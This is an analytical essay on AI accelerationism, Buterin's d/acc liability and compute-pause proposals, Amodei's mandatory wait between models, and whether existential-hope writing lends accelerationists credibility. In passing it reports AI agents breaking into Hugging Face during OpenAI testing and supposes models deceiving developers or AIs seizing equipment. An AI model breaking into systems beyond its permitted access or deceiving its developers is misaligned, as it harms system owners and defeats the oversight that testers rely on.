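Buterin found the criticism from AI safety researchers the most compelling. They argued that d/acc might work if strong AI were fifty years away, but that with AGI perhaps three years away and superintelligence three years after that, people also had to slow down the dangerous technology. He responded with two proposals in a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025).

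His first choice is liability, which lets people sue over harm from AI. He would start with users, since they decide how to use it. Users who have to pay for damage will prefer an AI that does what they intended over one that acts on its own. Because many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, he would extend liability to the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. This would give every hospital and data center a strong reason to improve its security, though it seems hard on owners who took reasonable care. Liability also offers no remedy if nobody survives the catastrophe to sue.

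Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if he became convinced that liability wasn't enough. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that needs three signatures every week from major international bodies to keep running, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would apply to every machine at once, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. The scheme would not cover consumer laptops.

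If capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's estimate for AI agents, a 90 percent cut would return the world to its capacity of about eighteen months earlier, and a 99 percent cut to that of three years earlier. That would seriously interrupt technological civilization but hardly end it. The bigger difficulty is that all three bodies must sign, so any one of them could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing. That is a lot of power to create in the name of decentralization, though a veto is less frightening than the power to give orders.

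In *d/acc*, Buterin calls both measures temporary, because he expects that what takes a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in five years. He wants to use the time to build defenses, and he wants public funding to pay for them. In one method he is developing, jurors compare two projects at a time and judge which contributed more to a third. AI models then extend these judgments to thousands of other projects, and the jurors' answers determine how much weight each model gets. This could be a good way to divide a fund, but it doesn't raise the money for one.

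Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Buterin considers AGI in eight years safer than AGI in four and thinks a four-year delay worthwhile, but finds a 400-year delay unacceptable. By the earlier calculation, a four-year delay is worthwhile for people alive now if it cuts the risk from AI by about three percentage points. A 400-year delay could never be worthwhile for them because they would all die before it ended. Buterin also questioned whether humanity can choose the slower path.

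He doesn't think doom is the likely result of the faster one either. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) replies to a well-known scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years and, in one ending, wipes out humanity. He notes that even in the pessimistic version, researchers can cure cancer and aging by 2029 and people can upload their minds. He argues that a world with such medicine would also be much better at stopping an engineered plague, so the scenario is inconsistent if only the attacker's abilities improve.

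The argument here uses a hopeful picture of medicine as evidence about risk, which neither the Manifesto nor the Foresight scenarios do. It works well for a human terrorist with a stolen AI, but is weaker for an AI that turns on people, because that AI, or a close copy, may be running the laboratories that would make the vaccine.

### The debate with Verdon

Buterin and Verdon argued about their two programs in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast episode of just over an hour and a half released on 25 March by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. Eddy Lazzarin, a16z crypto's chief technology officer, and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs, joined them. According to a16z crypto, they began with thermodynamics and later spent about 18 minutes on open-source AI, about 18 on autonomous agents and eight on whether to slow AI down. The producers summed up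 the dispute as whether people can steer acceleration at all.

Verdon and Buterin both fear concentrated power. Verdon worries most about a world government, while Buterin fears that AI could let a five-person board rule a whole country because the board would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate. Both therefore want AI to be widely distributed. Buterin describes d/acc as "a subspecies of e/acc" that is much more selective about what to build.

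Buterin and Verdon disagree about whether spreading AI widely is enough to prevent tyranny. Verdon relies on rivals to restrain each other. Buterin argues that when attacking is easier than defending, many armed rivals live under a constant threat of catastrophe until someone offers to protect everybody and then never gives up power. If so, Verdon's approach could produce the tyranny he wants to prevent.

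Buterin shares Verdon's doubt about slowing progress in general. He thinks a general slowdown can't last in a free world because whoever cheats gets ahead. But he believes people can hold back a particular technology for a while, because countries have kept nuclear weapons from spreading very far. Verdon wants no regulation of AI for now, while Buterin wants the off switch ready before anyone needs it. Buterin's position is easier to defend if warning signs appear late, since governments could hardly fit signature chips to the world's data centers during an emergency.

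### Two futures from the existential-hope program

Existential-hope writers have also taken up Buterin's ideas. In 2025, the Foresight Institute's existential-hope program released *AI Pathways*, a pair of scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers that run to 2035. In one, the world has adopted d/acc. In the other, people develop "tool AI", meaning advanced systems that remain under human control, are often narrow in scope, and speed up progress without replacing human judgment.

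The d/acc scenario relies on bottom-up coordination, technology that protects privacy, and infrastructure that can withstand attacks. Its contributors include Buterin, as well as Duettmann and Peterson of the Foresight Institute. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who helped coin "existential hope" ten years earlier, contributed to the tool-AI scenario. According to the Foresight Institute, that scenario explores whether people could get many of the benefits they expect from AGI without building it.

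These writers could point to tool AI when accelerationists object that their exception for AI is too large. If a narrow system can predict how a drug will behave in the body, patients could get the drug without anyone building an AI that makes its own plans. How much of the imagined future remains achievable depends on what such tools can do. They seem well suited to designing drugs and batteries, where people can state the problem clearly and check the answer. It is harder to imagine building a Dyson swarm with tools that wait for human judgment, because millions of machines would need instructions at once.

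Competition is the other difficulty for tool AI. Suppose an AI needs one minute for each step of a task and a person needs nine minutes to check it. A company that stops checking gets the work done ten times as fast. Buterin made the same point in his 2023 essay, writing that civilizations where humans take a back seat would outperform those where humans insist on control. Developers have moved toward agents, including the ones that broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. A tool-AI future would probably require laws, or customers who insist on being able to check the work, and Buterin's proposal to hold users liable might produce such customers.

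The two scenarios can overlap. In *d/acc*, Buterin recommends building AI as tools today and connecting it more closely to people later, so tool AI could be the first stage of his plan. The scenarios differ in where control would lie. A government could keep AI limited by licensing a few trusted companies, which would be safe in one respect but, to anyone who fears concentrated power, dangerous in another. Erkers discussed the trade-off between safety and speed, and ways to combine the two paths, in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025).

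The Foresight Institute's scenarios from the 2023 workshop mostly described end states, while *AI Pathways* also tries to describe how its futures could come about. The forecasting site Metaculus hosts questions about milestones along each path, which stay open until 2030, so readers will be able to compare the forecasts with what happens. Foresight presents the *AI Pathways* scenarios as starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements". But it chose two alternatives to the AGI race over a future in which a company builds AGI as fast as possible and everything goes well. That choice is about as close as the program has come to taking a side on speed.

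### Amodei's essays and his proposal to wait

Dario Amodei runs one of the companies in that race. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog essay by someone who works at OpenAI and Harvard, quotes his main medical forecasts, including the "elimination of most cancer", the prevention of Alzheimer's and a "doubling of the human lifespan". The blogger accepts that such a golden age is quite possible, then asks how people might fail to reach it.

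Amodei expects research to move at about ten times today's pace, not a thousand times, because experiments and clinical trials take time however clever the researchers are. For poor countries, he describes economic growth of 20 percent a year as a dream scenario. At that rate, an income of $2,000 a year would rise to about $12,400 in a decade. He is less confident about this than about medicine, because growth also depends on governments and on how people use the technology.

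Amodei also explains why he rarely writes about such things. He dislikes it when the heads of AI companies talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He also thinks that talk of uploaded minds and space travel sounds like science fiction and makes listeners take even the sober claims less seriously. His essay has little of the Manifesto's grandeur, but its promise of a doubled lifespan is much bolder than any medical promise Andreessen makes there, so a reader who judged the two by tone could easily think that Amodei expects less.

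In the same essay, Amodei writes that he concentrates on risks because they are the main thing standing between humanity and a very good future. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, proposes legislation that would require the leading laboratories to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would require a company that had built a much stronger model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

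A rule requiring a short wait between models would have little effect while AI progress is gradual and a large one if it becomes explosive, which is when people would most need the time. If a company produces a much stronger model every six months, and can do nothing useful on the next one while it waits, a 75-day wait slows it by 29 percent. If AI speeds up research until each model takes only a month, the same wait slows the company by 71 percent.

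Whether 60 to 90 days is long enough depends on what testers have to do. METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in the month after the break-in happened, so the wait would leave time to investigate a similar incident. If testers found that a model was deceiving its developers, fixing the model might take much longer, and the government would have to use its power to block further training.

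If Amodei's own hopes are right, waiting does more harm. If medicine is about to move ten times as fast as it does now, a 75-day delay would deprive patients of about two years of progress at today's pace. If AI were about to end all deaths, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lead to 10 to 15 million deaths, and would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.12 to 0.18 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive now. The harm should be smaller in practice, because the wait would apply to AI research, and doctors could use the new model in the meantime. But a company might go through many such waits, and the delays to later models would add up.

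David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry gets its regulators to serve its own interests. Andreessen had made a similar accusation in his June 2023 essay, using the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers. Both groups supported Prohibition in the US, the Baptists because they thought alcohol was wicked and the bootleggers because they sold it illegally. Andreessen thinks some AI executives who call for regulation are bootleggers, hoping it will protect them from competitors.

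Amodei had answered an earlier version of the charge in October 2025, when Sacks accused Anthropic of scaring people to obtain favorable rules. Amodei replied that harming startups made no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers. He also noted that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

The exemption is the stronger part of this reply, because a company can sell to thousands of startups and still want protection from the few that might become rivals. A wait before using a much stronger model would also burden the leading companies first, including Anthropic. But if every competitor had to wait equally long after reaching the same level, the leader would keep its lead over all of them except those abroad. Outside testing could also take a far larger share of a small laboratory's income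 than of Anthropic's.

Amodei has a stake in the outcome, and so does Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies that would have to follow the rules. Those interests are a good reason to read the details closely, but they aren't evidence about how dangerous the models are. A legislator who suspects Amodei's motives but shares his worry could adopt the waiting period, exempt small developers, and pay for the tests with public money.

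## Whether accelerationists gain credibility from hope writing

The charge is that hope writing lends accelerationists credibility, because readers accept their claims about speed more readily when people known to be careful use the same imagery. Ord, Buterin and Amodei all take the dangers of AI seriously, and between them they have written hopefully about settling other worlds, ending aging and curing most diseases. Someone who read them first might find the same images more believable in the Manifesto, and then trust Andreessen when he writes that slowing AI is a form of murder.

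Accelerationists gain credibility from hope writing only if readers take the shared images as a sign that a writer is careful about risk. If readers just like the thought of living for centuries among the stars, accelerationists would benefit from it even if nobody had ever written about existential hope. Whether the images are such a sign depends on whether careful writers use them more often than others do. Suppose you think 30 percent of people who write about AI are careful about risk, and that 60 percent of the careful ones mention starships but only 30 percent of the others do. If a writer mentions starships, your estimate that the writer is careful should rise from 30 to 46 percent. If both groups mention starships equally often, it should stay at 30.

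Readers could come to associate accelerationists with careful writers if, for example, accelerationists cite those writers, use a similar name, appear on the same podcasts, or get mistaken for them.

### Citations

Instead of footnotes, Andreessen lists 56 "patron saints" in the Manifesto and promises that anyone who reads them will become a techno-optimist too. About half are economists or champions of free markets. The list also includes Nick Land, Ray Kurzweil, the Ayn Rand character John Galt, and Verdon and Bayeslord under their Twitter handles. It includes no researchers on existential risk or existential hope.

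At least three of the saints took the end of humanity seriously. In 1955, Bertrand Russell publicly warned with Albert Einstein that nuclear war might end the human race, and John von Neumann published an essay called "Can We Survive Technology?" *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) quotes an early book in which Kurzweil gave a planet at our stage "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for a chance of failure not far below half. Andreessen could have cited any of these warnings to look careful about risk, but he mentions none of them.

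The founders of e/acc refer to existential-risk research more often, usually to attack it. Verdon comes closest to claiming some of its authority when he adopts Bostrom's term and says that e/acc aims to minimize existential risk to life as a whole. In an interview that Truthdig quotes, he also said that "EA and e/acc align on quite a few things" because both care about civilization and the benefit of all. But in the same answer he complained about people who obsess over "fictitious stories" of doom, which would weaken any impression that he had weighed the same dangers and found them small.

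Hope writers could also lend Andreessen credibility by praising him, even without shared imagery. Robin Hanson, who spoke at the Foresight workshop in 2023, wrote a response to the Manifesto that Buterin's *My techno-optimism* groups with the more positive ones. This supports the charge that accelerationists gain credibility from hope writing, but only weakly, because Hanson has long doubted the more alarming predictions about AI and isn't known mainly for caution.

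### Names

Verdon explained the name "e/acc" in the 2023 Twitter conversation. "EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them a bit," he said, according to diyhpl.us, and he credited a friend called Zesty with coming up with it. But he also gave "effective" a serious meaning, which Truthdig quotes as finding the actions with "the highest impact on the expansion of the scope and scale of civilization". That is very close to how effective altruists describe their own aim. He also called e/acc a kind of "emergent altruism", which he expects to arise from competition.

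A newcomer could easily take e/acc for a branch of effective altruism, or at least for something equally rigorous. Molly White complained in Citation Needed that either label lets people brand themselves as a "deep-thinking do-gooder". But this credibility comes from effective altruism, not from hope writing, and its value depends on the audience. When the founders chose the name in 2022, effective altruism was rich and widely admired. That November, the cryptocurrency exchange run by its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed.

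In *P(doom)*, an article for Imperial College's student newspaper, Dhruv Mathur reports that on 16 September 2026 an X account linked to the US Department of War posted a picture of President Trump captioned "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country." Torres notes that about two weeks later the *Economist* called effective altruism the century's biggest idea. An accelerationist who uses the word "effective" may therefore gain some trust among *Economist* readers but lose it among people who liked the post.

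Hope writers have borrowed the second half of the name "e/acc". Buterin used "/acc" in d/acc, and the Foresight Institute then built a scenario around his term. There seems to have been demand for such a variant. Truthdig quotes a Twitter user who asked whether there was an e/acc "for everything but nukes, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance".

Verdon's pseudonym, "Beff Jezos", also borrows from the name of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Lex Fridman interviewed the two men back to back, and says in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript that he did so deliberately. If a famous name did help e/acc, Bezos's may have helped more than any philosopher's.

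Bayeslord gave a different explanation for the movement's success in the conversation on diyhpl.us. He said many people already held these beliefs and only lacked a word for them. He added that the founders were too busy to write long rebuttals, so they published a few principles and left critics little to attack. If he is right, e/acc could have spread just as fast without seeming respectable to anyone.

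### Shared platforms

The Existential Hope podcast has had both Peter Diamandis and Stuart Russell as guests. Someone who heard both episodes in a row might feel that their views belong together. But Diamandis didn't found e/acc, and neither Verdon nor Bayeslord is a guest on any of the eight episodes the Foresight Institute features. The program has closer ties to people who study existential risk. One of its fellows is Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill's co-author on the essays about how good a surviving civilization would be.

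When e/acc's founders do appear with people who are cautious about AI, they usually argue. In Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, Verdon and Bayeslord spend much of the episode explaining how they differ from effective altruists and why they think AI safety is "the wrong frame". Nathan Labenz joins them to debate AI safety, and a later part of the episode covers the case for it. The podcast directory Chartable lists a debate of more than two and a half hours between Verdon and Connor Leahy, who heads the AI company Conjecture and is well known for warning about AI danger. When Hsu interviewed Verdon at Lighthaven, he joked that they had barricaded the door against "an army of doomers".

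Long debates probably give e/acc some standing, because the organizers treat it as worth answering, but they also make it hard for listeners to believe that the two sides agree about risk. The charge that hope writing gives accelerationists credibility would apply better to a conference or podcast where an accelerationist and a risk researcher each describe the same wonderful future and nobody asks them about the dangers.

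Buterin's 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* is the nearest thing to a joint product. He thanks Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Jaan Tallinn, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm. A reader who recognized all three names might trust d/acc more, but Buterin wrote the essay to disagree with Andreessen.

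### Readers who treat the camps as one

Press coverage has mostly treated the two camps as distinct. Fortune (2023) reported that e/acc's followers criticize "decels" and especially like to target people who want to slow AI down for humanity's safety. In Truthdig, Torres complains that journalists covering OpenAI's boardroom fight presented the two groups as opponents. People who learned about the groups from the news that autumn would have had little reason to confuse them.

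Some essayists treat hope writers and accelerationists as one group. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, read technology writers for a course and decided that they were preaching. He discusses Bostrom, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and Elon Musk as members of one religion. He compares Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 to a preacher's vision of the end times, and notes that Musk also sells cars and AI. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, writes about an "AI cult" and cites Musk and a paper by Bostrom among the evidence for its beliefs.

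The charge that accelerationists gain credibility from hope writing depends on readers who see the resemblance between the two and trust accelerationists more because of it. Kahn and Maréchal see the resemblance but trust both groups less for it. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a sympathetic reader looks for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and finds none. He writes that e/acc is "about all the things we used to discuss in the extropian mailing lists". He trusts it because it reminds him of the extropians, whose lists were active two decades before anyone wrote about existential hope.

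These are a few people with strong opinions and places to publish them, so their views can't show how an ordinary reader of the Manifesto reacts or how many readers know that hope writing exists.

### Common ancestry

The Turing Church essay suggests a simpler explanation for the shared imagery, that both groups inherited it. Gebru and Torres made the best-known version of this argument in 2023, when they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect technology to advance so fast that it transforms human life, and cosmists hope to spread through space and even redesign galaxies. Rationalism here means the community around websites such as LessWrong. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies grew out of one another, and Torres argues in Truthdig that the ideologies started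 the race to build AGI.

Torres doesn't think e/acc needs its own letter in the acronym TESCREAL. In the *Truthdig* essay, Torres concedes that accelerationists and longtermists disagree about how dangerous AGI is, whether governments should regulate it, and whether the goal is to maximize energy use or value. But Torres finds far more agreement between them, and so calls their fight a "family dispute". Both groups want an enormous population spread over many galaxies, both talk about preserving the light of consciousness, and both generally dislike regulation, though longtermists make an exception for AGI. On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres would place the two about an inch apart and both three feet from AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased algorithms.

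The history of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the most famous people warning about AI, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original mission was to "accelerate toward artificial intelligence", an aim similar to Verdon's.

Several writers repeated the thesis in the autumn of 2026. Mathur explains it in *P(doom)* to readers wondering why the Pentagon would care about effective altruism. Colleagues told Maréchal that the acronym puts people off, and she mentions alternatives such as Adam Becker's "ideology of technological salvation". In November, Torres described longtermism as extropian transhumanism plus expansion into space, built on utilitarian ethics, and announced plans for an institute to oppose the whole bundle of ideologies.

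Torres's newsletter also contains an example of Kurzweil influencing people who now disagree about AI. According to the *New York Times* profile it discusses, Amodei spent an evening in 2007 telling a friend about Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Torres read the book at about the same time, came to accept its vision, and later worked as a research assistant on Kurzweil's sequel. Andreessen named Kurzweil a patron saint. Andreessen now wants to accelerate AI, Amodei builds it while asking for mandatory delays, and Torres wants to stop them both.

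This is also a reason to be careful with the bundle, since people who got their images from the same sources can draw different conclusions from them. Torres's map puts accelerationists and longtermists an inch apart because it compares their pictures of the far future. A map of what they want governments to do about AI next year would be more useful to a legislator, and it would put Yudkowsky's ban and Verdon's opposition to any regulation at opposite edges, with many AI ethicists somewhere between them.

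The people in the bundle also reject parts of it. Verdon disagrees with the utilitarian ethics that Torres considers the foundation of longtermism, and in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* he and Bayeslord distance themselves from transhumanism. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare and have little interest in AGI, as Torres acknowledges in Truthdig.

A reader commenting under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* on LessWrong thought the main difference was whether someone believes markets will align AI with human interests on their own. This is a better dividing line than optimism, because two people can expect equally wonderful things from AI but vote differently on regulation if they disagree about whether competition makes companies build it safely.

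Common ancestry explains the shared imagery whether or not we accept the rest of the thesis. Spanish *agua* and Italian *acqua* (water) are alike because both come from Latin, and neither language had to borrow from the other. To show that accelerationists borrowed from hope writing, we would look in their work for features that hope writing developed after the two separated, such as the terms "existential hope" and "eucatastrophe", and the idea of a long reflection before settling the galaxy. None of these appears in the Manifesto or the *Notes*.

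The images, such as Strauss's cheap electricity and Kardashev's scale, are decades older than either camp. Andreessen credits some of his to Buckminster Fuller and Julian Simon, and hope writers have drawn on similar sources. The Foresight Institute awards a nanotechnology prize named after Richard Feynman, and Stewart Brand wrote the foreword to Peterson's *Unbounding the Future*. Feynman and Brand are both on Andreessen's list.

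So accelerationists probably didn't take their imagery from hope writers, but the charge is about the effect on readers. Someone who admires Ord might find the Manifesto more respectable because of the resemblance, even if Andreessen had never heard of Ord.

### What each camp wants its images to do

Verdon designed e/acc to spread. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that around the end of 2021 he saw pessimism about technology going viral because algorithms amplified it, and that he felt a responsibility to build "a movement of viral optimism". Fridman quotes him calling e/acc a memetic optimism virus (a meme is an idea that people pass on by imitation). The Twitter conversation on diyhpl.us calls it a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity", meant for talented friends who had become depressed about the future. American Optimist's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*,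 an episode of Joe Lonsdale's podcast, introduces it as a "cultural counterforce".

Hyperstition, the idea behind this, is sound in some cases. Suppose you can join a risky project that pays you 4 if enough other people join and nothing if they don't, or keep a safe job that pays 1. Joining is the better choice if you think there is more than a 25 percent chance that enough others will join. If everyone puts the chance at 20 percent, nobody joins and the project fails, as they expected. If a stirring essay raises everyone's estimate to 30 percent, they all join and the project succeeds. Banks likewise fail when enough depositors expect them to.

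This works only when the outcome depends on what people expect of each other. A cracked bridge doesn't become safer because drivers trust it, and neither does an AI that nobody has tested properly. Worry can also prevent the thing people worry about. In the late 1990s, programmers feared that computers would fail at the start of 2000, so they spent years fixing them, and very little went wrong.

Verdon uses the same word for a second mechanism. He told Hsu that people obsessed with bioweapons start to explore dangerous designs, and then a virus leaks from a laboratory. This is a reasonable fear, and Nielsen has a similar one about research into defenses. But here the danger comes from what researchers make, and they could avoid it by handling fewer dangerous viruses while worrying just as much. Verdon also warns that people who threaten to bomb data centers could provoke a war with machines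 that want to survive. The title of Diamandis's episode, about how AI learned to be a villain from Hollywood, suggests another route, since AI models learn from what people write, including stories about murderous robots.

The Foresight Institute, by contrast, wants to coordinate people toward good futures. This is like the risky project in the example, except that people have to agree on what the project is. Two readers may both be excited by abundance while one imagines a basic income and the other imagines deregulation. An idea can spread among people who would disagree about the details, but those people can't coordinate for long.

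The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz gives a more critical account of the same mechanism. In The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, she argues that a prediction is often a command disguised as a description. If an executive says that AI will do your job next year, and your employer believes it and reorganizes the company, the prediction comes true because people obeyed it. Véliz would rather we prepare for several futures than rely on predictions.

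Hyperstition is also a reason to trust such images less. A writer who thinks optimistic forecasts come true when people believe them has a motive to publish even those he considers unlikely, so Verdon's forecasts deserve less weight as evidence. Some of the same caution applies to Existential Hope, which also wants to inspire people, although its staff say their hope is grounded in what science can achieve.

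### What experiments show about stories and opinion

The largest relevant experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three surveys with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another saw five about its immediate risks, and a third saw five about its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

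The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first survey and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second survey they appeared to lower people's rating of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it didn't reappear in the third survey. Every group in the third survey thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

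A few headlines can slightly change beliefs about AI risk, but Hoes and Gilardi didn't test whether hope writing gives accelerationists credibility. That test would need differences in style and source, whereas they gave every headline the same style and didn't tell participants that any came from a particular camp. They also didn't ask how much participants trusted a writer. Their positive headlines were about AI's capabilities, and the article doesn't report whether those headlines made people less worried about catastrophe.

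*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI system that helps people write themselves into a specific future event. The system seemed to change attitudes to satellites more than attitudes to science funding, probably because fewer people had firm views about satellites. In the control groups, political ideology explained 3.9 percent of the variation in attitudes to science funding but only 0.7 percent for satellites. Few people have firm views about Dyson swarms, so vivid writing might change opinions about them quite easily. Views about regulating AI may be harder to change now that politicians campaign on the subject.

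People can like a future without supporting the policy that leads to it. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) analyzed the responses of 1,654 people to messages about two futures, one in which society acts on climate change and one in which it doesn't. People who felt better about the future with climate action also supported climate policy more. But when the analysis controlled for how people judged the two futures, a version of the message built around a future child was associated with slightly lower support than no such message. These results were exploratory, and people who already favored climate policy may simply have liked the future with climate action more.

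A Dutch experiment offers some evidence against Verdon's view that gloomy stories hold technology back. For *Narrative influence on support of a public policy*, de Lint, Roßmann and Vostroknutov (2024) wrote two short stories about bleak futures, one ruined by climate change and the other by dependence on foreign energy. Participants then played a game in which they could contribute money toward a new nuclear plant, the kind Andreessen wants to build. Those who had read a bleak story contributed more.

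Stories about remote possibilities may also move people less than stories about everyday life. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They write that extinction narratives have not produced sustained public action. If that is because extinction seems too remote, stories about settling the galaxy may fail to mobilize people for the same reason.

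These experiments mostly measure public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open how such narratives affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. This matters for the charge because accelerationists don't need most of the public to trust them, and a few investors and officials who find the imagery respectable could make much more difference.

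### Credibility in the other direction

Hope writers may also have gained readers from accelerationists. Verdon had about 50,000 followers when Forbes identified him, and the Manifesto was famous within days. Buterin opened *My techno-optimism* with a discussion of it, and many people who came for Andreessen must have gone on to read about air filters and vaccines. The name d/acc also gave hope writers a label with a suffix that accelerationists had made popular.

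The same association can make readers trust hope writers less. In the starship example, suppose readers think that 30 percent of careful writers mention starships but 60 percent of careless ones do. If they first gave a writer a 30 percent chance of being careful, they should lower it to 18 percent when the writer mentions starships. Someone who first met the imagery in the Manifesto, or in an interview with Musk, could reasonably trust a Foresight scenario about life in space less for the same reason. Maréchal is nearly as dismissive of well-meant projects as of the companies, writing that no amount of "AI for Good" will change what the industry wants.

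Accelerationists can also damage public support for growth policies, which hope writers need too if they want cheaper energy and faster medicine. Fortune quotes Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, who warned in October 2023 that treating much of society with contempt would "turn people against the politics and policies of growth".

The evidence that hope writers lose trust this way is thin, but somewhat better than the evidence that accelerationists gain credibility from hope writing. Kahn and Maréchal reject hope writing and accelerationist writing together in print. The admirer of e/acc at Turing Church says he admires it because of extropianism and his libertarian politics, and doesn't mention anyone who studies existential risk.

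### A study that could decide

An experiment could test the charge that hope writing lends accelerationists credibility. Participants would first read an essay by someone introduced as an expert on existential risk. Half would read a version with starships, cheap energy and long lives, and half would read a version that makes the same points about risk without that imagery. Everyone would then read an accelerationist argument against slowing AI, with the imagery for half and without it for the rest. Finally, they would rate how credible and careful the accelerationist seems and how strongly they agree that slowing AI would do more harm than good.

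The researchers could take some of their questions from *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, which measures how people see scientists, including their credibility and prudence. The study found that Americans' views of AI scientists didn't improve between 2024 and 2025, and that their strongest concern was unintended consequences. Prudence is the most relevant measure here, because the charge is that accelerationists look more careful than they are.

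Suppose the average credibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, came out like these invented figures:

| Essay by the risk expert | Accelerationist argument without imagery | Accelerationist argument with imagery |
|---|---|---|
| Without imagery | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| With imagery | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The imagery adds 0.1 points for readers who hadn't seen the expert use it and 0.3 points for those who had. The 0.1 is the appeal of the images, and the extra 0.2 is the credibility the accelerationist gained from the expert. If the charge is right, that extra amount will be above zero. If ratings typically vary by about one point from person to person, the researchers would need around 3,100 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.2-point effect. Hoes and Gilardi recruited nearly that many for each of their first two surveys.

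A third version of the first essay, with the same imagery but written by a science fiction writer, would test whether familiarity with the imagery is enough to raise trust in the accelerationist. If this version raised trust just as much, the expert's reputation for caution would not explain the effect. Reversing the order of the two texts would test whether reading accelerationists lowers trust in hope writers. Officials and investors may react differently from the public, so the researchers should also run a smaller version with legislative staff and technology funders.

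A clear effect in the laboratory might still matter little outside it. If reading a hope essay raises trust in the Manifesto by 0.2 points, but only 2 percent of the Manifesto's readers have read one, the average gain across all its readers is 0.004 points. So the researchers should also ask a sample of the Manifesto's readers what they had read about the future before it, and whether they can name anyone who studies existential risk.
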